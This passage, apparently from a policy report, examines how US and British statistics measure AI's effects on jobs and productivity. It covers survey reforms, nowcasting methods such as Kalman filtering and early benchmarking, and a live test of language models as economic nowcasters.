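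It is hard to decide who owes the tax. A tax inspector would have to establish that AI, and not a fall in claims, caused the eight job cuts, and the company could avoid the question by not replacing people who leave. A tax on AI software would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on the redesign. If AI raised productivity without displacing anyone, the software tax would be a tax on growth alone.

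Governments need less certainty about the cause to compensate workers. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs whether the reason is AI, interest rates or bad management, so it works the same in all four cases. But it doesn't cover young people who were never hired.

Requiring disclosure is a middle course between taxing and doing nothing. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large employers report to the Labor Department any layoffs caused by AI. The resulting official count would rely on employers' stated reasons, so it would have the same faults as the unofficial counts.

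### Paying for better numbers

Congress has agreed more readily on measurement. It attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". That spring Warner, Hawley and seven other senators pressed for action in a letter to the bureau, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau that named three surveys, according to *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank.

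The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth follows the same people for decades, and a new group starts in 2027. Adding AI questions now would eventually show how early use of AI affects careers. The questions have to be added before the first interviews, but the results would not help policymakers in the next few years.

The monthly household survey could produce results much sooner. The foundation proposes three short questions: whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Because the same people already report their jobs, hours and pay, researchers would no longer have to guess who uses AI from how exposed their occupation is to it. But the sample would still be too small to track narrow groups such as young programmers.

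The senators wanted the third survey, the monthly one on job openings and turnover, to collect the occupations and wages of people whom firms hire and lose. The foundation advises against this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and a longer form could drive some of them away. The foundation would rather add occupation, hours and work location to the wage records that nearly all employers already file with the states every quarter. A near-complete count by occupation would have made the dispute over young workers' jobs much easier to settle, and statisticians could use the records of hours to check the payroll survey's average hours.

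States control those records, so the federal government would have to require the change, pay for it or persuade the states to make it. A draft from the House Appropriations Committee recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards. Employers would have to translate their job titles into official codes, which the foundation suggests language models could do.

Each of these changes would mostly improve data on jobs. Another bipartisan bill, the AI DATA Act, would broaden federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on AI's effects on the labour force, according to CSIS. Neither the directive nor the senators' letter, as the foundation describes them, covers faster measurement of services output or firms' uncounted spending on training and reorganisation. Better wage records would still leave out founders and contractors. If Congress funds only these changes, the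 data would show displacement sooner and in more detail but productivity gains as late as before, so a policy meant to close the timing gap could widen it.

The foundation's proposed yearly supplement is a partial exception. It would ask workers how many extra hours they would need without AI, which would give a rough estimate of productivity by occupation, though people are poor judges of their own time.

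### Data from the companies that sell AI

The Labor Department has also sought data from technology companies. According to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary, said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with firms including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, which would share data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. "The government does not have the data," he said. He promised to publish the findings.

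The companies can supply a nearly immediate record of which tasks people give to AI, which no survey has, but they cannot see how the work affects their customers' hiring. OpenAI may know that an insurer's staff sent it 50,000 claims letters last month, but not whether the insurer hired fewer clerks. The arrangement also has the weakness that the senators saw in the Fed's task force, because companies that profit from AI adoption would help to describe its effects. Publishing the underlying data with fixed definitions, rather than only summaries, would meet much of that objection.

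Sonderling expects AI mostly to help workers and create new jobs. He may be right, but he is in charge of the data and has already taken a side on what they will show.

Trust in the statistics is already low, which Sonderling blames on a large downward revision to job growth published after the 2024 election. In the summer of 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the figures. Economists of different political views warned that such interference could undermine confidence in the data. In 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime economist at the bureau, to replace her.

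The episode matters for AI because the bureau's revisions will grow if AI changes how quickly companies open and close. A commissioner who fears dismissal for a large revision has a reason to keep revisions small, and the first information lost would be the late data that show whether jobs disappeared.

### Which signal each decision followed

| Decision | Signal behind it | Was it in the official data at the time? |
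|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve rate cuts in late 2025 | Weak hiring | Yes, without a cause |
| Sanders' proposed tax on replacing workers | Predicted job losses | No |
| Britain's lower productivity forecast | Years of weak productivity | Yes, partly from a survey with known faults |
| CBO's AI adjustment | Expected productivity gains | No |
| The White House growth forecasts | Expected gains and an investment boom | The investment, but not the gains |
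| The directive to the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Fear of displacement, and missing data | No |

None of these decisions followed job losses that official statistics had traced to AI. The rate cuts come closest, because CBO describes further cuts in 2026 as a response to labour market risks. But weak hiring had several causes, and the Fed would have responded to any of them.

Policymakers do not seem to have overreacted to early job losses, since laws to tax or restrict AI remain proposals. Early optimism about productivity, however, is already in budgets. CBO's estimate is cautious and could turn out to be too low. The administration's is large enough to determine whether the same spending plans look affordable, and it came before the statistics showed any gain that economists could credit to AI. Fear of job losses has influenced the measurement bills more than optimism has, and so far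 it has led Congress to ask for more data.

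## How well nowcasting shortens the delay

Congress has mostly responded to late statistics by asking for new data. Economists can also get earlier answers from existing data by nowcasting, which means estimating a figure for the current or just-ended period before the official one comes out.

A forecaster who builds a nowcast works in five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as job growth in March. The forecaster has to decide whether to predict the first published figure or the figure after all later corrections, because the two can differ a lot.
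2. Gather faster indicators, such as payroll companies' records, claims for unemployment benefit and surveys of managers.
3. Weight the indicators by how closely each one has followed the target in the past.
4. Update the estimate whenever a new figure comes out.
5. Score the result, using only the numbers that a forecaster would have had on the day.

Researchers often get the last step wrong. Before April 2026, official figures showed that 34 of the 50 US states had gained jobs in 2025, but after the yearly revision only 22 had, according to the FRED Blog's *Revisions to 2025 state employment* (2026). Testing a method on the revised series therefore uses information that nobody had in January. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive, which stores vintages, meaning each series as it stood on past dates.

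### Mixing monthly and quarterly figures

Productivity is a quarterly statistic, but many of the indicators that could predict it are monthly. For a series that statisticians count every month, such as jobs, simple arithmetic connects the two. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be growth in the three months of a quarter, and $x_{-1}$ and $x_0$ growth in the last two months of the quarter before. Growth in the quarterly average is then roughly

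$$g\approx\tfrac13x_{-1}+\tfrac23x_0+x_1+\tfrac23x_2+\tfrac13x_3$$

Growth in the first month of a quarter counts fully toward the quarterly average because it raises the level in all three months. If firms cut jobs by 0.3 percent in March, the average for January to March falls by only 0.1 percent, and the other 0.2 percentage points appear in the next quarter.

Most indicators of output have no such exact link to it, so the forecaster estimates the weights from past quarters:

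$$y=a+b\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3)+e$$

Here $y$ is quarterly output growth, the $x$ terms are monthly readings of an indicator such as factory orders, and $e$ is the part the indicator misses. In the middle of the quarter, the forecaster uses a version with only the first month's reading and accepts a larger error. A daily indicator would have about 60 weights, far too many to estimate from perhaps 80 past quarters. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) solves this by making the weights follow a smooth curve with only a few parameters.

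### One update with the Kalman filter

A dynamic factor model handles many indicators at once. It assumes that they all partly reflect one hidden series $f$, such as the true pace of job growth:

$$x_{i,t}=\lambda_i f_t+e_{i,t},\qquad f_t=a+\rho f_{t-1}+u_t$$

The first equation makes indicator $i$ equal to the hidden series times a constant, plus an error. The second makes this month's hidden value depend on last month's. The Kalman filter is a procedure that predicts the hidden value, compares the prediction with each new reading, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is

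$$K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the variance of the error in the current estimate and $R$ is the variance of the error in the new reading. A reading with small errors moves the estimate further.

Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, applied a small model of this kind to private job growth. (Decker, who later analysed the payroll revisions, is a co-author.) The model uses two measures, the official payroll survey and an index they built from the records of the payroll company ADP. In one version of the model, the monthly error has a standard deviation of about 63,000 jobs for the survey and about 65,000 for the ADP index.

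Suppose the model predicts growth of 50,000 jobs this month, with a standard error of 70,000, and the ADP index then shows a loss of 40,000. The fraction is $70^2/(70^2+65^2)=0.537$, so the estimate moves a little over half the way to the ADP figure, to about 2,000, and its standard error falls to 48,000. A week later the official survey shows a gain of 20,000. The fraction is $48^2/(48^2+63^2)$, or about 0.36, so the estimate rises to about 8,000 and its standard error falls to 38,000. Without the ADP index, the final standard error would have been 47,000.

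The model gives ADP's data and the official survey nearly equal weight. When Cajner and colleagues approximated the model with a weighted average of the two, the best weight on ADP was 49 percent. This makes sense because ADP's clients employ about a fifth of private-sector workers, while the firms that answer the official survey employ about 15 percent. The household survey has much larger errors, and when it replaced ADP in the average, its best weight was only 4 percent.

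Averaging two independent sources with errors of this size roughly halves the error variance. If measurement error were the only noise, a steady loss of 50,000 jobs a month would then stand out in about half the time. But true job growth also varies from month to month, and more payroll records can't remove that variation.

### How well private payrolls predict the official count

The official job count is an estimate with a sampling error of about 65,000 private jobs a month, which limits how well anyone can predict it. To consistently get a smaller error, a forecaster would have to predict which employers happened to be in the sample. In tests on data for 2013 to 2017, a model by Cajner and colleagues that included ADP data had a typical error of 70,700 jobs, close to this limit.

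ADP data add little to what forecasters already know. From 2007 to 2018, a model without ADP data or market forecasts missed the final monthly jobs figure by 99,000. Adding market forecasts cut the error to 84,000, and adding the ADP index as well cut it to 80,000.

The ADP index was more useful when the economy turned down. By August 2008, early in the Great Recession, the official figures then available showed a loss of about 750,000 private jobs. The index showed a loss of about 1 million, and the final count was 1.4 million. From 2008 to 2010, the index missed the yearly benchmark by an average of 200,000 jobs, while the official survey missed it by 490,000.

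After that, the official survey became more accurate than the ADP index. From 2013 to 2017 the index overestimated job growth every year, by an average of about 610,000, while the survey missed by about 200,000 in one direction or the other. Over the whole decade, the index's typical error against the benchmark was 0.49 percent of private employment and the survey's was 0.36 percent. With about 135 million private jobs, those errors would now be roughly 660,000 and 490,000. If AI eliminated a steady 50,000 jobs a month, the loss after a year would be 600,000, which is less than the index's typical error, so the index alone could not confirm it.

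### Why private samples drift

The official survey starts from a random sample of employers, while ADP's data cover only its clients, which may grow faster or slower than other firms. Cajner and colleagues reduce this problem by following only firms that appear in the data in two consecutive weeks and by reweighting firms by size and industry to match the tax records. But these adjustments cannot correct for differences between ADP's clients and other firms of the same size in the same industry. For example, a firm that is growing or shrinking quickly may be more likely to change its payroll provider.

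If ADP's clients grow even 0.04 percentage points a month faster than other firms, the index overstates job growth by about 54,000 a month. That is less than one month's sampling error, but after a year the index is 0.5 percent too high, which is about the size of the yearly errors that Cajner and colleagues found.

The drift is a particular problem for AI, because it could look the same as the effect economists want to measure. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a meeting of about 40 economists and other experts, notes that private labour data over-represent larger and more digitised businesses and jobs that need medium or high skill. AI use is concentrated in the same businesses and jobs. The data therefore show where AI is having an effect but tend to exaggerate its size nationally. If ADP's clients adopt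 AI faster than other firms and hire less as a result, the index will fall too fast, and a forecaster using only the index can't tell by how much.

Cajner and colleagues correct the drift each year by benchmarking the ADP index to tax records, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does with its own survey. The tax records then determine growth from one March to the next, and ADP supplies the monthly changes in between and all growth since the latest correction. The index starts drifting again the month after each correction.

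### Early benchmarking

Nobody has to wait for the official correction to use the tax records. The Philadelphia Fed's *Early Benchmark Methodology* (2023) describes how its economists correct each state's job count every quarter, when new tax records come out. For each sector, the economists start from the last officially corrected level and apply the growth in the tax records:

$$\text{corrected jobs}_t=\text{corrected jobs}_0\times\frac{\text{tax count}_t}{\text{tax count}_0}$$

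They add up the sectors to get the state total. For the months that the tax records don't cover yet, they apply the survey's growth rates to the corrected level. For example, if a sector had 100,000 jobs in September and the tax records show growth of 0.5 percent by December, the corrected level is 100,500, even if the survey's estimate is 101,200. They then apply the survey's January growth rate to 100,500 to get the January estimate.

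The Philadelphia Fed's *Early Benchmark Revisions of State Payroll Employment*, published on December 12, 2024, gave an early warning of the biggest recent national revision. It found that job growth from March to June 2024 differed significantly from the survey's figures in 27 states and was lower in 25 of them. The official national correction for those months came out 14 months later, in February 2026.

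This warning showed the direction of the error but not its size. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *About the Early Benchmarks*, the sum of the state estimates does not accurately measure national employment, and the bank's economists need more years of results to learn how well the estimates predict national revisions.

A national estimate from the same records can be very accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a preliminary one about five months before the final benchmark. Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026) reports that the survey overcounted March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs in the preliminary estimate and 862,000 in the final one. The 49,000-job difference was 0.03 percent of employment, so the preliminary estimate removed about 94 percent of the survey's error.

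Tax records can also correct forecasts that are too pessimistic. After the large cut to 2025 job growth, many economists expected another one for the year to March 2026. Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) reported on June 23 that tax records for about three-quarters of that year no longer pointed to a cut. In August, the bureau's preliminary estimate was an overcount of only 79,000 jobs.

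Quarterly corrections also help to show when a change happened, which the yearly benchmark cannot do. The total correction for the year to March 2026 is small, but it seems to combine larger errors in opposite directions. Continuum Economics expected lower figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 and higher ones for the fourth. The Philadelphia Fed's *Early Benchmarks for All 50 States and the District of Columbia* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that job growth from September to December 2025 was significantly different than previously estimated in ten states, and higher in seven of them. The quarterly pattern matters more than the yearly total to an economist asking whether exposed industries cut jobs before or after a particular AI system came out.

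The table gives the size of the errors in these tests.

| Estimate | What it misses | Typical or actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Official survey, up to a year after the last correction | Yearly benchmark, private jobs | 0.36% (about 490,000 jobs today) |
| ADP index, same period | Yearly benchmark, private jobs | 0.49% (about 660,000 jobs today) |
| Forecast using ADP and other indicators | Final monthly job growth | 70,700 jobs |
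| Survey and ADP combined | True monthly job growth, according to the model | 34,000 jobs |
| Preliminary benchmark for March 2025 | Final benchmark, all jobs | 49,000 jobs (0.03%) |

The 34,000 is smaller than in the worked example because that estimate also uses later months' data, which a forecaster would not have in time.

### Tax data every month

British statisticians get a count of employees from tax records every month, so they don't have to wait for a quarterly return. Barbas and colleagues found a gap between productivity estimates based on this tax count and those based on the household survey. The gap is far too large to close by improving the survey's weights.

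Australia went further and published payroll statistics every week from January 2020 to March 2025, using records of the tax that employers withhold from wages. Decker suggests that the United States could learn from this, since nearly all American employers also withhold tax and send it to the Internal Revenue Service. Another option is a larger survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in 2015 that adding 85,000 employer accounts would cost $16 million a year. A larger sample would reduce sampling error but not the bias from firms that refuse to answer.

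### Nowcasting productivity

A productivity nowcast subtracts a nowcast of growth in hours from a nowcast of growth in output. Most of its error comes from output, as in the official figures. Suppose a nowcast at the end of the quarter typically misses the first official estimate by 1.2 points, and this error is independent of later revisions, which have a standard deviation of 2.17 points. Its total error against the revised figure is then $\sqrt{1.2^2+2.17^2}=2.5$ points. Even a nowcast that predicted the first estimate perfectly would have an error of 2.17 points, and it would arrive only about five weeks before that estimate.

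Output estimates improve when economists combine sources. The United States measures GDP by adding up spending and again by adding up incomes, and the government revises both. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2018) uses several releases of both measures in one model, because comparing releases helps to separate two kinds of error, called noise and news. A noisy early figure is the truth plus a random mistake, so an unusually high first estimate will probably come down. When the error is news, the early figure is the best possible guess from incomplete information, and its revisions are unpredictable. A forecaster should therefore adjust a noisy first estimate towards the average but leave the estimate alone if its error is news.

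Their combined measure fits the data better than an earlier one that uses a single release, and the additional releases made the most difference in the quarters before the Great Recession. Analysts in early 2008 faced a problem similar to today's, because they had to judge whether something had changed from figures that could still be revised.

### Finding the trend

Even with perfect quarterly figures, economists could not be sure whether a few good quarters were the start of a lasting rise in productivity growth. Kahn and Rich, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, addressed this with a regime-switching model. It assumes that trend productivity growth is always at one of two rates, fast or slow, and occasionally switches between them. The model gives the probability that trend growth is currently fast, and updates it with each quarter's data.

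The updating works like odds in a bet. In simplified form,

$$\text{new odds of fast}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{chance of this quarter's data if fast}}{\text{chance of this quarter's data if slow}}$$

Suppose the fast speed is 3 percent a year, the slow speed is 1.5 percent, and quarterly growth varies around either one with a standard deviation of 4 points. A quarter with 3 percent growth raises the odds of the fast speed by only 7 percent, because such a quarter is almost as likely under the slow speed. If the odds start at 1 to 9, they become even after 31 such quarters, or nearly eight years.

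Kahn and Rich shortened the wait by adding hourly pay and consumption to the productivity data. Over long periods both should grow about as fast as productivity, but their quarterly fluctuations differ, so a change in all three is stronger evidence than a change in one. If the additional series halve the noise in the example, the odds become even after eight quarters, about as long as Kahn and Rich's model would have needed in the late 1990s.

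The method detects only large changes quickly. With the same reduced noise but a rise in productivity growth of only 0.38 points, the gain that would accompany a loss of 50,000 jobs a month at constant output, the odds would take about 30 years to become even. A model with only two growth rates might also classify a modest AI gain as the slow trend and an unprecedented one as merely the fast trend. Pay may also be a less reliable signal than it was in the 1990s. If AI lets firms produce more with fewer people and most of the gain goes to profits, pay would lag behind productivity and the model would miss the change.

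Combining payroll sources could reveal a steady job loss months earlier, while faster productivity figures shorten a wait of years by only weeks. Better nowcasting would therefore probably widen the gap between detecting job losses and detecting productivity effects.

### Adjusting for hidden investment

To correct productivity figures for the hidden investment behind the J-curve, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use companies' market values. If each dollar of a firm's recorded AI assets adds $\lambda$ dollars to its market value, they take the excess over one dollar as the value of the procedures, skills and data that came with it:

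$$\text{hidden investment}=(\lambda-1)\times\text{recorded investment}$$

The result then goes into the formula for true TFP growth. In principle, the method can show an AI-related gain before it appears in measured output, because investors pay for profits they expect in later years.

Estimates of hidden investment based on share prices can change when nothing inside the firm does. Suppose a dollar of AI assets adds $3 to market value, implying $2 of hidden investment. If share prices fall 12 percent, as the Nasdaq had from its October record by November 5, 2026, the dollar adds only $2.64 and the implied hidden investment falls to $1.64. That is an 18 percent drop in estimated investment, even if the firm carried out all its planned training.

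In an earlier example, uncounted investment was 2 percent of output and grew 10 percent a year, while the capital stock grew 4 percent. Official TFP growth was 1 percent, so true growth was 1.1 percent. With the share-price fall in the same year, uncounted investment appears to shrink by about 10 percent, and the adjusted figure for true growth drops to 0.7 percent. An economist who trusted this figure would conclude that technological progress had slowed, when only investors' opinions had changed.

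Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating the ratio over decades, so one bad year has little effect on it. But a ratio estimated from 1962 to 2017 doesn't show how much reorganisation AI needs today. Asking firms what they spend on training and redesign would avoid relying on share prices. Those figures would still need converting into value, because a firm can spend a lot on ineffective training.

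### Early signs of new work

Payroll statistics pick up new work late or not at all, so nowcasting it requires signs that come before the first payslip. A founder typically registers the business, then finds customers, then hires someone. The Census Bureau publishes a monthly count of applications to start businesses, which makes them the fastest of these signs.

Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found more business formation in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. Marchesi and Tang estimate an increase of more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release, and Bena, Bian and Giannetti estimate about 20 percent. Census Bureau researchers found that new-business applications that mention developing or using AI jumped in 2023, and that those applicants were more likely than others to become employers.

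To turn applications into jobs, a forecaster has to know how many applicants go on to hire:

$$\hat N_t=\sum_k A_{t-k}\,h_k\,j$$

Here $A_{t-k}$ is the number of additional applications $k$ months ago, $h_k$ is the share that make a first hire $k$ months after applying, and $j$ is the average number of jobs created by each business that hires. If 10 percent of 100,000 additional applications lead to a first hire, and each of those businesses creates three jobs, the total is 30,000 jobs. But AI may change both figures. If it makes businesses so easy to start that more people try without much commitment, and so easy to run that they need fewer staff, the figures might be 8 percent and two jobs, for a total of 16,000. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found that the new firms were smaller.

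Counts of businesses without employees capture work that never reaches a payroll. The number of these businesses rose by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, compared with an average of 2.7 percent a year from 2012 to 2023. At the average rate, the increase would have been about 820,000, or about 740,000 less. However, the 2024 count came out almost 21 months after the year ended. A forecaster could use past years to estimate how the count follows business applications, then use new applications to nowcast it.

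First hires appear later than applications but are much better evidence of paid work. The jobs also tend to last. Esposito and Zhang calculate that groups of firms that started between 1978 and 1993 still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs after five years, even with the losses from firms that closed. It is therefore reasonable to count new work as established from the date of the first hire.

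None of these signs covers new tasks inside existing companies. For those, Esposito and Zhang cite Revelio Labs' count of people in AI-related roles, which grew 19 percent between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3 percent for all other roles. Some of that growth may come from giving old jobs new titles.

### Language models as nowcasters

Language models can read the news and official releases as they come out, so they are natural candidates for nowcasting. Testing them on past data is unreliable, because they may have memorised the published figures in training. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested them live on 16 US indicators with release dates from December 2025 to May 2026. Four models with web search estimated each indicator every hour until its official figure came out.

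The main score uses the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of 1 means a model perfectly anticipated the reaction, and 0 means it did as well as the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively tying the consensus, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models scored somewhat lower. All four models scored near zero on payrolls and the unemployment rate. They did better than the consensus on production and housing but generally worse on inflation.

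In a later test in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better as a team of copies, with one researching and another checking, than it did alone. The team scored 0.020 and the single model scored −0.080. The single model strayed too far from the consensus and was right about the direction only 38 percent of the time, while the team strayed less and was right about the direction 54 percent of the time. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

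The indicators did not include productivity or hours worked. For jobs, matching professional forecasters is about the best anyone could expect, because existing forecasts are already close to the limit set by sampling error. Language models could still be useful for producing cheap hourly estimates, or for classifying job titles and business applications that nobody has time to classify by hand.

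The usual scoring rewards a nowcast for matching the first published figure, whether or not that figure is right. A nowcast of 48,000 new jobs for December 2025 would have looked perfect, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics soon revised that gain to a loss.

### Why a good nowcast can still mislead

A nowcast can remove most of the publication lag, but it has the same recording lag as the figure it predicts. If official payrolls leave out freelancers, an accurate nowcast of payrolls leaves them out too. To reduce the recording lag, the forecaster has to predict a better figure, such as the benchmarked job count or all paid work, including freelancers'.

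AI could also break the historical patterns that nowcasts depend on. Forecasters often use employment to predict output, because firms that hire more usually produce more. Suppose that in the past each percentage point of growth in hours came with 0.8 points of output growth. If AI lets firms cut hours by 0.5 percent without losing any output, the model will lower its output estimate by 0.4 percent and show a productivity gain of only 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The nowcast would miss the other 0.4 points until the official output figure came out. Forecasters can reduce this risk by leaving labor data out of the output model and relying on direct evidence such as sales, orders and electricity use.

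Predicting a change does not show what caused it. Lee (2026), in *Position*, notes that firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages can lead firms to invest in it. An insurer may buy an AI system because it cannot find clerks. Its records would then show AI use and few new clerks, and a model could use one to predict the other very accurately even though AI had not taken anyone's job. A forecaster can add AI exposure to a nowcast to see where jobs are falling, but comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones has the same problems as in the employment studies.

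### Jobs, new work and productivity together

Separate nowcasts of jobs and productivity can contradict each other because they may be based on different estimates of hours worked. A joint nowcast would use the same estimates for both and show the uncertainty around each number. The table gives an invented example for one year. The error for payroll hours is close to the usual gap between the survey and the benchmark, and the error for output is close to the average revision to GDP. The error for work outside payrolls is a guess.

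| Growth over the year | Estimate | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll hours | −0.4% | 0.4 | −1.2% to +0.4% |
| Contribution of new work outside payrolls | +0.4 points | 0.3 | −0.2 to +1.0 |
| All paid hours | 0.0% | 0.5 | −1.0% to +1.0% |
| Output | +2.0% | 0.9 | +0.2% to +3.8% |
| Output per payroll hour | +2.4% | 1.0 | +0.4% to +4.4% |
| Output per paid hour of any kind | +2.0% | 1.0 | 0.0% to +4.0% |

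The chance that payroll hours fell is about 84 percent, but the chance that total paid work fell is only 50 percent. A minister who saw only the payroll figure would wrongly think displacement was nearly certain. The wide range for productivity would also discourage anyone from budgeting for a boom.

A joint model would also update related estimates as soon as one was corrected. If new tax records lowered payroll hours by another 0.3 percent, output per payroll hour would rise by about 0.3 percent the same day, not 22 days later as in the official figures of 2026.

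The forecaster could also put an error band around the timing gap. To do this, the forecaster would use the model to simulate thousands of possible future paths for jobs and output, add realistic measurement errors, and record when each change would first become detectable. The share of paths in which the job loss is detectable first estimates the probability that the hypothesis holds for an effect of that size. This method doesn't assume in advance that one signal leads the other.

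The estimate of new work would be the least reliable part, because it depends on how many business applicants go on to hire and how many freelancers replace their lost wages. The Census Bureau could estimate how many applicants hire by linking business applications to later wage records. To estimate how many freelancers replace their wages, it could link the tax returns of businesses without employees to their owners' earlier jobs. This would show how many owners had recently left payrolls and how much of their old income they had recovered.
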